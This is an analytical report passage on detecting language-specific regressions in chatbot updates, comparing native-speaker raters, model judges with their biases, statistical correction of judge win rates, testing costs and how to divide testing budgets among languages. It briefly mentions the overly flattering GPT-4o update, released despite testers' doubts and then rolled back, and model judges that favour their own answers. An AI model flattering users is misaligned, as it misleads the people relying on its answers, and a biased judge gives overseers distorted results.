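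Ordinary users can judge better than linguists whether an error matters. A linguist may object to a loanword that teenagers in Warsaw use, or prefer a formal tone that most people would find odd in a chat. It makes sense for ordinary users to compare the answers and for a linguist to explain the differences the users notice.

Employees who speak the language are the easiest raters to find. They can test a confidential model the same day and keep asking it questions when something seems odd. But they know the product, may guess which version is new, and often work in English all day, which may make English-sounding phrases seem normal to them. They are also unlikely to represent users in age, education or region. Researchers are also tempted to use convenient raters, and all of Valentini and colleagues' annotators were co-authors of the paper. Employees are good for a first check, but at least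 one rater should come from outside the company.

Sometimes no suitable reader is available. *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners* couldn't get any ratings for Czech, which has about ten million speakers. *Lost in Translation: Do LVLM Judges Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) had trouble finding evaluators for 25 languages, so it translated its test material back into English and had an English speaker check it. This can reveal a changed meaning but not clumsy wording, because the English speaker never sees the text in the other language, and very stiff Tamil can be translated into fluent English.

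### When no metric confirms an objection

OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, then promised to give such doubts more weight. That promise leaves open how much one person's objection should count. If any speaker of any language can veto an update, personal taste will delay releases that help almost everyone.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an update causes a regression in 1 language out of 20, and that a native speaker objects to 70% of real regressions and 10% of harmless changes. With one reader in each of 50 languages, the company should expect six or seven objections per update, of which only about 27% will be justified. If a second reader, working independently and blind to the versions, also objects, the probability of a real regression rises to about 72%. Given rates like these, a reasonable rule is that one objection triggers a second reading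 on new prompts, and two independent objections to the same fault block the release in that language until someone has investigated.

A metric should be used to dismiss a speaker's complaint only if it could have detected the fault. Correct language labels can't rule out a complaint about stiff Slovenian, because they only show which language the text is in. An A/B test with 300 Slovenian comparisons can't rule it out either, because it would miss anything but a very large drop. If a speaker claims that a phrase has become more common, a count showing that it appears equally often in both versions does answer the claim, although the phrase may still be worth fixing.

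Whether to delay the update also depends on how serious the fault is. A complaint that the new version gets the polite form of address wrong in Korean justifies a delay even if only one reader raises it, because the mistake could offend people and a second Korean speaker can check it within a day. A preference for one synonym over another can wait for the next update. If the company can choose the model by language, it can keep Korean users on the old version while it investigates and release the new one to everyone else.

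## Whether a model judge can replace native speakers

A model judge can compare 5,000 pairs of Slovenian answers overnight, far more than native speakers can read in a spot check. If its verdicts match those of native speakers in every language, a developer can get a precise win rate for each language before release and skip most human checks. But judges may be unreliable in smaller languages, where developers need them most because native speakers are hardest to find and A/B tests have the least data.

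Many researchers have used model judges without checking that they work in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges in several languages or in low-resource languages, which have little text or data for training models. Eight papers never compared the judge with human or reference labels, and three of those eight covered low-resource languages. Another paper built a judge for five languages but checked it against human judgments only in English.

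### How a judge produces a win rate

The judge receives the user's message, the two versions' answers and instructions on what makes a good answer. It either names the better answer or scores both, in which case the higher score wins. A program then counts the wins, losses and ties in each language.

Model judges agree with native speakers much more often when they see both answers together. In the Meta study of 47 language varieties by Whitehouse and colleagues, GPT-4.1 matched the native speakers' verdict of win, loss or tie for 59% of pairs when it scored both answers together, but for 42% when it scored them separately.

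A model judge's verdict can depend on the order of the answers. *BayesJudge* (2026) showed each pair to three judges in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs, and on 794 of them it chose whichever answer came second. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave conflicting verdicts on only 142. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges and found the least order bias in reasoning models and the largest models, but these can still be biased. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave conflicting verdicts on 55.6% of the pairs in one set of long texts. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, but a judge with that many ties provides little information.

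Some judges also favour longer answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found this bias strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones. A team that uses a cheap judge should therefore check whether the new version writes longer answers in some languages.

The evidence on whether judges prefer their own answers is mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer changed this bias by only about 8%, so hiding the names hardly helps. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that judges favoured their own model family. Two versions of one chatbot usually belong to the same family, so a family preference should benefit both. Using the new version itself as the judge is a bigger risk, which a team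 can avoid by choosing a judge from another company.

### Problems that arise between languages

A model judge may prefer text that sounds translated, which would be a serious weakness in a test for stilted Korean. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, gave GPT-4o 200 pairs of texts in each of 30 languages. Each pair contained a human-written text and the same text after machine translation into another language and back. They showed it each pair in both orders and kept only the consistent verdicts. GPT-4o rarely chose the machine-translated version in languages with plenty of training data, but did so much more often in those with little.

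A judge that guessed would choose the machine version half the time, so part of the increase may come from the judge being less able to tell the versions apart rather than from a preference for translated text. GPT-4o is also an old model. But a judge that either guessed or preferred translated text would miss an update that made the chatbot's Korean sound more like translated English. Zhang and colleagues trained their own judge to ignore signs of translation, and its bias was 56% to 80% lower than that of an ordinarily trained judge, depending on the test.

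Judges can also miss the most obvious regression, a reply in the wrong language. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) instructs its judge not to penalise an answer in another language if its main fact is correct. That makes sense in a study of factual accuracy, but a judge following the same instructions in a regression test would give full marks to a correct English answer to a Croatian question. It is safer to run language identification first and count a wrong-language reply as a loss, unless both versions made the same mistake.

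Judges don't always prefer English, however. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, gave four judges 419 comparisons in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of the two. When the two answers were translations of each other, the judges mostly called a tie, and when they didn't, they chose the Chinese answer more often. All four were most accurate in English, and 10.7% to 14.4% of their verdicts changed when the comparison was in Chinese or mixed. Some of those changes may be noise, since judges often change their verdicts when they repeat a comparison.

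A third problem is that a score of 4 in Finnish may not mean the same as a score of 4 in Telugu. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five model judges, the strongest being GPT-4o, evaluate correct reference answers from five datasets. Each dataset had the same items in several languages, and together the datasets covered 25 languages. A perfect judge would have accepted every answer in every language, but each judge's verdicts on the same items agreed across languages with an average kappa of only about 0.3.

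As with the Estonian ratings, a low kappa can go with high agreement. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers in one test and had a kappa of 0.14, so its verdicts in two languages still matched about 96% of the time. The maths results are more worrying because GPT-4o rejected 15% of the correct answers, and its verdicts in two languages differed about 20% of the time. The test measures agreement between languages, not with people, and these judges are now old.

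Newer model judges may score answers lower or higher than native speakers do. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 with native speakers of ten African languages and found that the judge usually gave lower scores, with larger gaps in Yoruba and Zulu than in Amharic and Somali. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash gave higher scores than the human annotator on all four criteria. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) tested four open models in 27 languages and found that writing the judge's instructions in the language of the answer raised some judges' scores and lowered others'. A team should therefore use the same judge and instructions for both chatbot versions, and should not rank languages by their scores.

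### The evidence on agreement with people

The case for model judges has become stronger since 2024. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models and judges in 23 languages by having them pick the better of two answers, and found that they did significantly worse outside English. *MM-Eval* (2024) tested 12 judges and reward models in 18 languages and added problems that arise only in multilingual use. Zhang and colleagues ran both tests on newer models, along with the English benchmark on which *M-RewardBench* is based.

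| Judge | English original | M-RewardBench, 23 languages | MM-Eval, 18 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 85.8% | 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.8% | 88.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 86.1% | 82.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' judge, based on Qwen3-8B | 91.0% | 91.4% | 87.5% |

On M-RewardBench, the gap between judges' scores in English and their average in the other languages has almost disappeared. But the benchmark's questions and answers are translated from English, so a judge can do well by comparing the content of the answers without noticing whether the Finnish, for example, is natural.

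Judges also do well when the question is narrow or the language is a major one. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark of law exams, found that four judges followed expert scores about equally well in English and German. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), Gemma 4 31B labelled whether replies in five Indian languages gave the user any real help. Native speakers reviewed 320 labels per language, and their agreement with the judge (kappa) was 0.85 to 0.91 in four languages. In Telugu, it was only 0.56, mostly because of four prompts.

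A second judge, GPT-6 Luna, wouldn't have revealed the Telugu problem, because it agreed with the first judge at a kappa of at least 0.86 in every language. Adding more judges may not help either. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, the majority vote of eight judges agreed with people less than a single small judge trained on human preferences did.

Agreement is much lower when the two answers are close in quality. In *Turning Speech Language Models into Multilingual Listeners*, a model judge and native speakers of eight languages agreed on 75.6% of the comparisons for one model but only 52.4% for another, whose answers were about as good as the baseline's. Kappa was about 0.19 both times, so the higher percentage probably came from one side winning most of the comparisons. Successive versions of a chatbot are likely to resemble the second case.

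GPT-4.1's 59% in the Meta study looks poor too, but people don't always agree with each other. *MindTailor* (2026) cites an English study from 2023 in which two people gave the same verdict 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without them. The two studies used different answers, so the comparison is only rough.

The Meta study also trained a small judge whose agreement with native speakers ranged from 82% in Turkish to 38% in Bengali. This range is weaker evidence than it seems that judges fail in some languages, because each variety had only about 38 test pairs on average. If the judge's true agreement had been 60%, its average, in every variety, chance alone would have spread the results from roughly 42% to 78%.

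Model judges fail most clearly at assessing the quality of the language itself. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether more than 50 models could tell which sentences were ungrammatical, using sentences in 30 languages written by linguists at the language-services company RWS. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.36, and the models mostly erred by accepting ungrammatical sentences. The linguists had selected the sentences that current models found hardest, so the models should do better on ordinary mistakes. Still, a judge that misses an error such as a wrong word ending can't penalise an update for making that error more often.

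*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges' scores with those of native speakers for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. The judges did worst on correct use of Bashkir, the criterion that matters most here. Their rank correlation with native speakers on that criterion was 0.16, which is not distinguishable from chance, compared with 0.46 for grammar and 0.33 for coherence. They also ranked GPT-2 above a much newer Russian model for correct use of Bashkir, while native speakers ranked the newer model higher.

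### When the judge's error cancels out

A model judge that gives the wrong scores can still measure a change correctly if it makes the same error on both versions. Suppose native speakers would rate the old version's Korean 4.0 out of 5 and the new version's 3.6, because the share of answers that sound translated rose from 10% to 90%.

| Who scores | Old version | New version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
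| Native speakers | 4.0 | 3.6 | −0.4 |
| A judge that adds 0.5 to every Korean answer | 4.5 | 4.1 | −0.4 |
| A judge that adds 0.6 to answers that sound translated | 4.06 | 4.14 | +0.08 |

The first judge's scores are too high, but it measures the drop correctly. The second judge's error depends on style, which the update changed, so that judge's scores show a slight improvement.

In the Igbo study, the judge would be more reliable for a before-and-after test on one criterion than on another. On the first, the judge's average score was 1.56 and the annotator's was 0.77, and they gave identical scores to only 22% of the answers. But they ranked the answers in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.88, so much of the judge's error would cancel when comparing two versions. On the second, the correlation was only 0.28, so a difference between versions could easily be the judge's mistake.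 This second correlation is uncertain because the study had only one annotator, who gave almost every answer a zero on that criterion.

Even an error that affects both versions equally doesn't cancel in a win rate. If the judge picks the answer people prefer with probability *a*, whichever version wrote it, and people prefer the new version at a rate *w*, the judge reports

50% + (2*a* − 1) × (*w* − 50%).

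If *a* is 70%, a true win rate of 43% appears as 47.2%. A 7-point loss would therefore pass a 3-point non-inferiority margin, however many comparisons the judge made. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports 68.3% agreement between a judge and human preferences on an older collection of chatbot comparisons, so 70% isn't too pessimistic.

The best published test of whether judges treat two versions equally comes from Whitehouse and colleagues. They further trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write more like a native speaker and compared the new version with the old one in ten widely used languages.

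| Who compared them | New version wins | Old version wins | Ties | New version's win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge trained on human ratings | 69.7% | 9.6% | 20.7% | 80.0% |
| Native speakers | 55.7% | 35.2% | 9.1% | 60.3% |

The judge correctly rated the new version better overall, but it found only about a quarter as many losses as the native speakers did. Random mistakes would have pulled the new version's win rate below 60%, towards 50%. The judge gave it 80%, so the mistakes must have favoured the new version. If the judge had made the same error in a language where people preferred the new version only 40% of the time, that language would have appeared to improve.

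Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that judges give high scores to exaggerated native style. The training probably contributed, because the new version learned from the scores of another judge trained on the same human ratings. It may have learned what such judges score highly as well as what people like. A company that trains its chatbot with a judge should therefore not use a similar judge to approve the release.

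The error can also disadvantage the new version. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a judge wrongly rejected 13 correct answers in a balanced sample from an old and a new method, nine of them from the new method. With only 13 cases, that split could easily be due to chance.

### Correcting the judge with human comparisons

A team can combine the judge's large sample with a smaller human one. It has the judge compare thousands of pairs in a language, has native speakers compare a few hundred others, and runs the judge on those as well. The human sample shows how far off the judge is, and the team subtracts that error from the judge's overall result. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In the form given by *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the estimate is

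corrected win rate = *J* − (*j* − *h*),

where *J* is the judge's win rate for the new version in the large sample, *j* is the judge's rate in the human sample, and *h* is the native speakers' rate there. If the large sample has *n* pairs, the human sample has *m*, there are no ties, and the judge and the people disagree on a share *f* of the human sample, the variance is

*J*(1 − *J*)/*n* + [*f* − (*j* − *h*)²]/*m*.

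Suppose the judge prefers the new version in 52% of 5,000 pairs of Korean responses. In another 400 pairs, rated by both the judge and native speakers, the judge prefers the new version in 210 (52.5%) and native speakers prefer it in 184 (46%). They disagree on 60 pairs (15%). The judge's rate is 6.5 points higher than the native speakers', so the corrected win rate is 52 − 6.5 = 45.5%.

| Estimate | New version's win rate | 95% interval |
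|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 52.0% | 50.6% to 53.4% |
| Native speakers alone | 46.0% | 41.1% to 50.9% |
| Corrected judge | 45.5% | 41.5% to 49.5% |

The judge alone indicates a significant improvement, and the human sample alone is inconclusive. The corrected estimate shows that Korean has probably got worse.

The gain in precision is modest, however. Although the judge compared 5,000 pairs, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 600 human comparisons, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's error. If the judge and the people disagreed on more than about a quarter of the pairs, this formula would give a less precise estimate than the human comparisons alone.

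*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains a refined method that avoids this by giving a less accurate judge less weight. In the Korean example, the best weight is about 0.65, and the 400 human comparisons are worth about 750. With a judge that agrees with people 68% of the time, they would be worth only about 460.

The size of the human sample also matters. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found in simulations that tests on uncorrected judge scores raised too many false alarms, while corrected tests kept them at the intended rate. It sets a minimum of 15 human labels, partly because earlier work found that with very few labels, the correction can do worse than the human labels alone. But 15 comparisons are far too few to detect a loss of 3 points, since even the 400 in the example leave an uncertainty of 4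 points either way.

Native speakers must also compare answers from the current update, because an earlier sample shows only how the judge treated an earlier change in style, and the current update may change the style differently. The pairs should be a random selection from the same prompts, since a sample of only the pairs that were difficult for the judge would exaggerate its error. Calibration therefore provides more information from the same amount of human work but doesn't eliminate the need for it.

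### What would settle the dispute

A convincing study would compare current judges with native speakers on several real updates of a major chatbot, in perhaps 30 languages, including Yoruba, Telugu and others with little training data. It would publish the judge's error in each language for each update. If judges and people disagreed on 15% of the pairs, about 2,500 pairs per language for each update would be enough to measure that error to within 1.5 points.

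The study should also include deliberate regressions, such as Korean answers rewritten with English sentence patterns or the wrong level of politeness. Otherwise, if none of the updates had damaged any language, a judge that misses regressions could still look accurate.

If the judge's error stayed within the release margin in every language and for every update, including the deliberate regressions, companies could reasonably drop most routine human comparisons. They would still need a few native speakers to look for kinds of fault the study had not included. If the error changed from update to update, companies would need a new human sample each time, even if the judge's average agreement was high. No published study comes close to this design. The nearest, the Meta comparison, tested one change to one small model in ten well-resourced languages, and its results support continued human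 checks.

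## What better coverage costs and which languages get it

A company that offers its chatbot in 40 languages could have native speakers compare the old and new versions in all of them before every release. With 200 comparisons per language, three raters per comparison and four minutes per judgement, the work comes to

40 × 200 × 3 × 4 minutes = 96,000 minutes = 1,600 hours.

Four minutes is a reasonable guess, since a short message and two answers of 300 words take about three minutes to read. Each language needs 40 hours, so three raters working at the same time could finish in about two days.

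If the three raters mostly agree, this test takes 40 hours of work and reliably detects only drops of about 10 points or more in a language's win rate. Giving each rater different pairs would provide 600 comparisons in the same time and lower that threshold to about 6 points. The team needs several raters on the same pair only to measure how well they agree, and a few dozen such pairs may be enough.

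### Raters and tokens

Chatbot companies rarely publish what they pay raters. *How People Use ChatGPT* reports paying people in four countries for their chat histories in line with the local minimum wage, but gives no amounts. This report therefore assumes rates of $10, $25 and $60 an hour, at which the 1,600 hours needed per update would cost $16,000, $40,000 and $96,000. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. At that pace, a company would pay about $200,000 a year at the middle rate.

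That is a lot for a start-up but very little for a company with more than a billion users, the number OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* gives for ChatGPT. Either company may also struggle to find three qualified Burmese readers at short notice.

A model judge is far cheaper. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for prompts of up to 200,000 tokens, according to *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026). Most languages need more tokens than English for the same content, because companies build tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens, from mostly English text. Serval measured the difference on professional translations of the same news articles.

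The table below applies these measurements to 200 comparisons in one language, where the judge compares each pair in both orders. It assumes 500 tokens of English instructions, plus a message and two answers that would take 1,000 tokens in English. It uses Google's price, but other companies charge different prices.

| Language and tokenizer | Tokens relative to English | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
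| English | 1.00 | 0.60 million | $1.20 |
| Hindi, Google's Gemma 3 | 1.34 | 0.74 million | $1.47 |
| Hindi, Alibaba's Qwen3 | 4.56 | 2.02 million | $4.05 |
| Khmer, Google's Gemma 3 | 2.43 | 1.17 million | $2.34 |
| Khmer, Mistral's Tekken | 14.32 | 5.93 million | $11.86 |

Khmer text takes almost six times as many tokens with Mistral's tokenizer as with Google's, and Burkert and colleagues found about the same ratio when they compared providers on other text. But even the most expensive row costs $12, while 40 hours of human reading cost $1,000 at $25 an hour. The extra tokens therefore don't justify leaving a language out of an automatic test.

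Input for all 40 languages would cost about $80 if they need twice as many tokens as English on average, which is close to the median Serval found. If output costs $12 per million tokens (another assumption) and the judge writes 500 tokens per verdict, the verdicts add about $100. Generating both versions' answers adds perhaps $150. The total is about $330, less than 1% of the cost of the human raters. Native speakers still have to check the judge, and reading 400 pairs once in each language takes them almost 1,100 hours.

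Comparing judge models by price per token can be misleading because some need more tokens for the same text. Claude's current tokenizer needed 84,000 tokens for an English text that most others encoded in 52,000 to 54,000, so at the same price per token it would cost about 60% more. In long conversations, the cost gap between languages can also be larger than the gap in token counts. In Serval's simulation, French needed 41% more tokens than English but at one point cost 112% more, because the software sent the whole conversation again at every turn and Google doubles its price above 200,000 tokens.

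Token counts matter more when a test or product limits the length of replies. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports that on GPT-5's tokenizer, African languages need a median of 1.88 times as many tokens as English, and Amharic needs 7.4 times as many. The Language Confusion Benchmark stops each reply after 100 tokens. In Amharic, that is about as much text as ten English words, which leaves little room for an error to appear.

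Changing the tokenizer in an update could by itself cause a regression. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) reports that Bengali needs 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 times as many with the tokenizers of two open models. If a developer switched from GPT-4o's tokenizer to either of the others and kept the same token limit on replies, the longest Bengali replies would shrink to about a third of their former length.

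### Delay, false alarms and privacy

The loss from delaying an update can exceed the expense of testing it. Suppose an update would benefit each of a billion users by 1 unit a day, but might have a fault that would harm each of a million Burmese speakers by 20 units a day for 30 days, or 600 million units in total. Delaying the update for everyone by three days would lose 3 billion units of benefit, so it isn't worthwhile even if the fault is certain. Keeping only the Burmese speakers on the old version for those three days would lose 3 million.

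False alarms also take up staff time. If a harmless update has a 2.5% chance of failing the test in each language, a company with 40 languages should expect one false alarm per release. Reading 200 new pairs to check the alarm takes 40 hours, and an engineer might spend another 16 looking for a cause that doesn't exist. With five separate checks per language, the company should expect five false alarms and 280 wasted hours per release.

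Reading real conversations reduces users' privacy, perhaps more in smaller languages. In the Indian chat histories collected for *How People Use ChatGPT*, 88.6% of the conversations in which people gave ChatGPT a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of those in which they expressed feelings or personal thoughts. Nigeria and Pakistan showed the same pattern, as did Brazil with Portuguese. Someone who reads only the Hindi or Tamil conversations will therefore probably see more about people's health, relationships and religion. The size of the gap is uncertain because only about a third of the conversations that software labelled as expressive were expressive.

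People are also easier to recognise in a small group, so *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* leaves out every country with fewer than 50 users to protect them.

A company can avoid some of this by asking for consent. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, 1,252 people shared about 200,000 conversations after a program on their own computers removed personal information such as names and email addresses. But these people were digitally skilled and did paid tasks online, so their messages may not resemble other users' messages.

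### How chatbot use divides among languages

A company knows how much traffic it has in each language, but outsiders have to rely on public sources, whose figures vary widely. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) and *WildChat* (2024) each contain about a million conversations from websites that researchers set up, and *ShareChat* (2025) contains 142,808 from five chatbot platforms. *State of AI* (2026) counts tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people compare models. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) groups people on ChatGPT's consumer plans by the language they write in most.

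| Source | English | Largest other language |
|---|---|---|
| *LMSYS-Chat-1M* | 78% of turns | Portuguese |
| *WildChat* | 53% of turns | Chinese, 13% |
| *ShareChat* | 61.8% of conversations | Japanese, 18.0% |
| *State of AI* | 82.9% of tokens | Simplified Chinese, 5.0% |
| *compar:IA* | 8.6% of prompts | French, 89.1% |
| OpenAI | Less than half of users | Spanish |

The results depend mostly on who uses each service. A French government site gets French prompts, and the developers who use OpenRouter mostly write in English. English probably makes up more than 82.9% of OpenRouter's content, since saying the same thing takes more tokens in most other languages.

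The public collections are least reliable for smaller languages. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) points out that more than half of the 15,000 WildChat conversations labelled German begin with the same request for ten keywords. One person or program may therefore have produced most of them. In *An bhfuil Gaeilge agat?*, Creo dropped messages of fewer than five words from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M because the language labels were often wrong.

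OpenAI's figures are the only ones that describe a major chatbot's recent traffic, and they leave out traffic from business plans. After English, the most common languages are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, but OpenAI's article doesn't give their shares. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest since July 2023. A million people are only about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, so a language can look negligible in a traffic report and still have a million users.

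Traffic also understates how many people might want to use a language. In *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people find out whether they are talking to an AI, most participants whose first language was Hindi said they used AI in English, while Spanish speakers used Spanish. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) examined 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found one each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian, although speakers of these languages make up about 14% of internet users.

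Poor answers may partly explain why people use chatbots less in languages other than English. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* reports that in Microsoft's data from 2024, use of these languages was low and rose only where models scored about 65% or more on a multilingual exam. This doesn't prove that better models caused the extra use, since languages with high scores also tend to be spoken in richer countries. Models have also improved since then.

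### Four ways to divide the budget

Suppose a company has 40 hours of rater time to divide among Spanish, Polish and Burmese, enough for 600 comparisons if one rater judges each. Its hypothetical chatbot has 50 million users in Spanish, 9 million in Polish and 1 million in Burmese. The table shows how many comparisons each language would get under four rules, and the smallest drop in win rate that the test could reliably detect with that many.

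| Rule | Spanish | Polish | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to users | 500 (6 points) | 90 (15 points) | 10 (42 points) |
| At least 150 each, the rest by users | 275 (8 points) | 172 (11 points) | 153 (11 points) |
| By likely harm | 375 (7 points) | 135 (12 points) | 90 (15 points) |
| Support only Spanish and Polish | 300 (8 points) | 300 (8 points) | None |

People who would divide the testing budget in proportion to each language's number of users argue that every user matters equally. By their reasoning, finding a fault in Spanish is worth 50 times as much as finding the same fault in Burmese, because it hurts 50 times as many people.

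But this doesn't justify a proportional split, because each extra comparison adds less than the one before. If the company wants to minimise the average detectable drop per user, it should divide the comparisons in proportion to the number of users raised to the power of two-thirds. Spanish then gets 431, Polish 137 and Burmese 32, so Burmese gets three times its proportional share even though every user counts equally. Spanish speakers also supply plenty of data in the live A/B test. A more serious objection is that dividing the budget by traffic can perpetuate neglect. If people avoid using the chatbot in Burmese because its answers are bad, the low traffic means those answers get fewer checks.

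A guaranteed minimum commits a company to testing every language it says it supports. A company that advertises Burmese should be able to say that someone compared the two versions in Burmese before the release. The minimum is also easy to audit, and in the example it lowers sensitivity for Spanish by only 2 points. However, a company can meet a badly written minimum with a test too small to find anything, such as ten comparisons per language, so it should define the minimum by the size of the drop the test can detect.

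Under the harm rule, a language's share depends on its number of users, how likely a fault is and how badly it would hurt them. The table is based on the assumption that a fault is three times as likely in Burmese as in Spanish, and four times as harmful to each user because Burmese speakers have fewer alternatives. Each Burmese speaker therefore counts as much as 12 Spanish speakers, and each Polish speaker as much as two.

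The chat histories in *How People Use ChatGPT* partly support this view. Health was among the most common topics in India and Brazil and one of the top five in Pakistan, and all three countries have far fewer doctors per person than rich countries. A confusing answer can do more harm to people who can't easily see a doctor. But the researchers could see only what people asked, not whether the answers helped or harmed them. The weights are largely guesswork, and a company could choose them to justify almost any budget. Harm may also depend more on the topic than on the language, in which case the company should test more health questions in every language.

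Supporting fewer languages and saying so is honest. The company can test Spanish and Polish properly, and Burmese speakers who read the list of supported languages will know that nobody has checked their version, so they can be more careful or choose another product. However, most people won't read the list, and the chatbot will still answer in Burmese. The company would also be giving up on one of ChatGPT's fastest-growing languages.

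The best rule is probably to fund enough testing in each language to detect a serious loss, then divide the rest of the budget in proportion to the number of users, adjusting for harm where there is good evidence. If a company can't afford the minimum in a language, it should say that it hasn't tested the update in that language.

### Cheaper ways to cover more languages

The company can put languages into tiers. Of the 40 languages in the original example, ten could keep the full 200 comparisons and 15 could get 50 each, all with three raters. In the last 15, one reader per language could check 20 pairs. This would cut the total from 1,600 hours to 570. But in the last tier, a fault that affects 5% of replies has a 36% chance of appearing in none of the 20 new answers.

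Another option is to run automatic checks in every language and have native speakers test only the languages where those checks raise an alarm. If that happens in six languages, the full human tests take 240 hours. This approach can miss faults that the automatic checks can't detect, such as Korean that sounds translated. The company can reduce that risk by also testing two randomly chosen languages without an alarm, which brings the total to 320 hours. Over several releases, these extra tests show how much the automatic checks miss.

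Spot checks can also rotate among languages. Testing eight languages per release takes 320 hours and covers all 40 in five releases. But if an update causes a regression in one language, there is only a one-in-five chance that readers will test that language before release. At GPT-4o's pace of about one major update every ten weeks, they would reach it about five months after the regression on average, and nearly ten months after in the worst case. They should compare the new version with the last one they checked in that language, because comparing it with the previous release would miss regressions from earlier updates.

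Related languages can share a test. If Danish, Norwegian and Swedish share 200 comparisons, the company saves 80 of the 120 hours that separate tests would take, though it still has to recruit readers in each language. The shared test works well for detecting faults that affect all three languages. But a 12-point loss in Danish alone would lower the combined win rate by only 4 points, too little for the test to detect reliably.

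A slower rollout limits the damage from faults that weak tests miss. If the new version goes to a random 5% of a million Burmese speakers, a fault reaches 50,000 people instead of a million. The company must then run two versions at once, and Burmese speakers wait longer for good updates too. If this happens with every release, they will always have an older product than English speakers. A time limit of, say, four weeks would help, with a human test if the live data are still inconclusive by then.

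The opt-in testing phase that OpenAI planned after the overly flattering GPT-4o update could also include speakers of smaller languages. Testers would know they were using an unfinished version and could agree to share their conversations. But volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, who may tolerate clumsy answers that would drive other people away.

### Prevention and late discovery

OpenAI has not published what it cost to roll back the overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company worked carefully to avoid new problems. The update also included work on memory and fresher data, so the rollback presumably removed some improvements.

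A fault in the chatbot's Burmese would probably take longer to discover than the flattery did, because far fewer people would see it and OpenAI's staff might not understand the complaints. The harm from finding it late depends on how many people the fault affects and for how long.

Suppose a human test costs $1,000 per language and release, an update causes a serious regression in 1 language out of 20, and the test finds 70% of these regressions. Then the company pays

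$1,000 / (0.05 × 0.7) ≈ $29,000

for each regression it catches. If the fault would otherwise affect a million Burmese speakers for 30 days, the test pays for itself as long as a day of bad answers does at least a tenth of a cent of damage per user. If people noticed the fault and the company fixed it within five days, as with the flattering update, the damage would have to be about half a cent.

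These figures depend heavily on the assumed regression rate, which no company has published. If serious regressions occur in only 1 language out of 200, the damage has to be ten times as large to justify the test. In the 30-day case, that is about one cent per user per day for a language with a million users, which is still a small amount. For a language with 10,000 users it would be about a dollar, and a cheaper check, such as one reader and 20 pairs, would make more sense.
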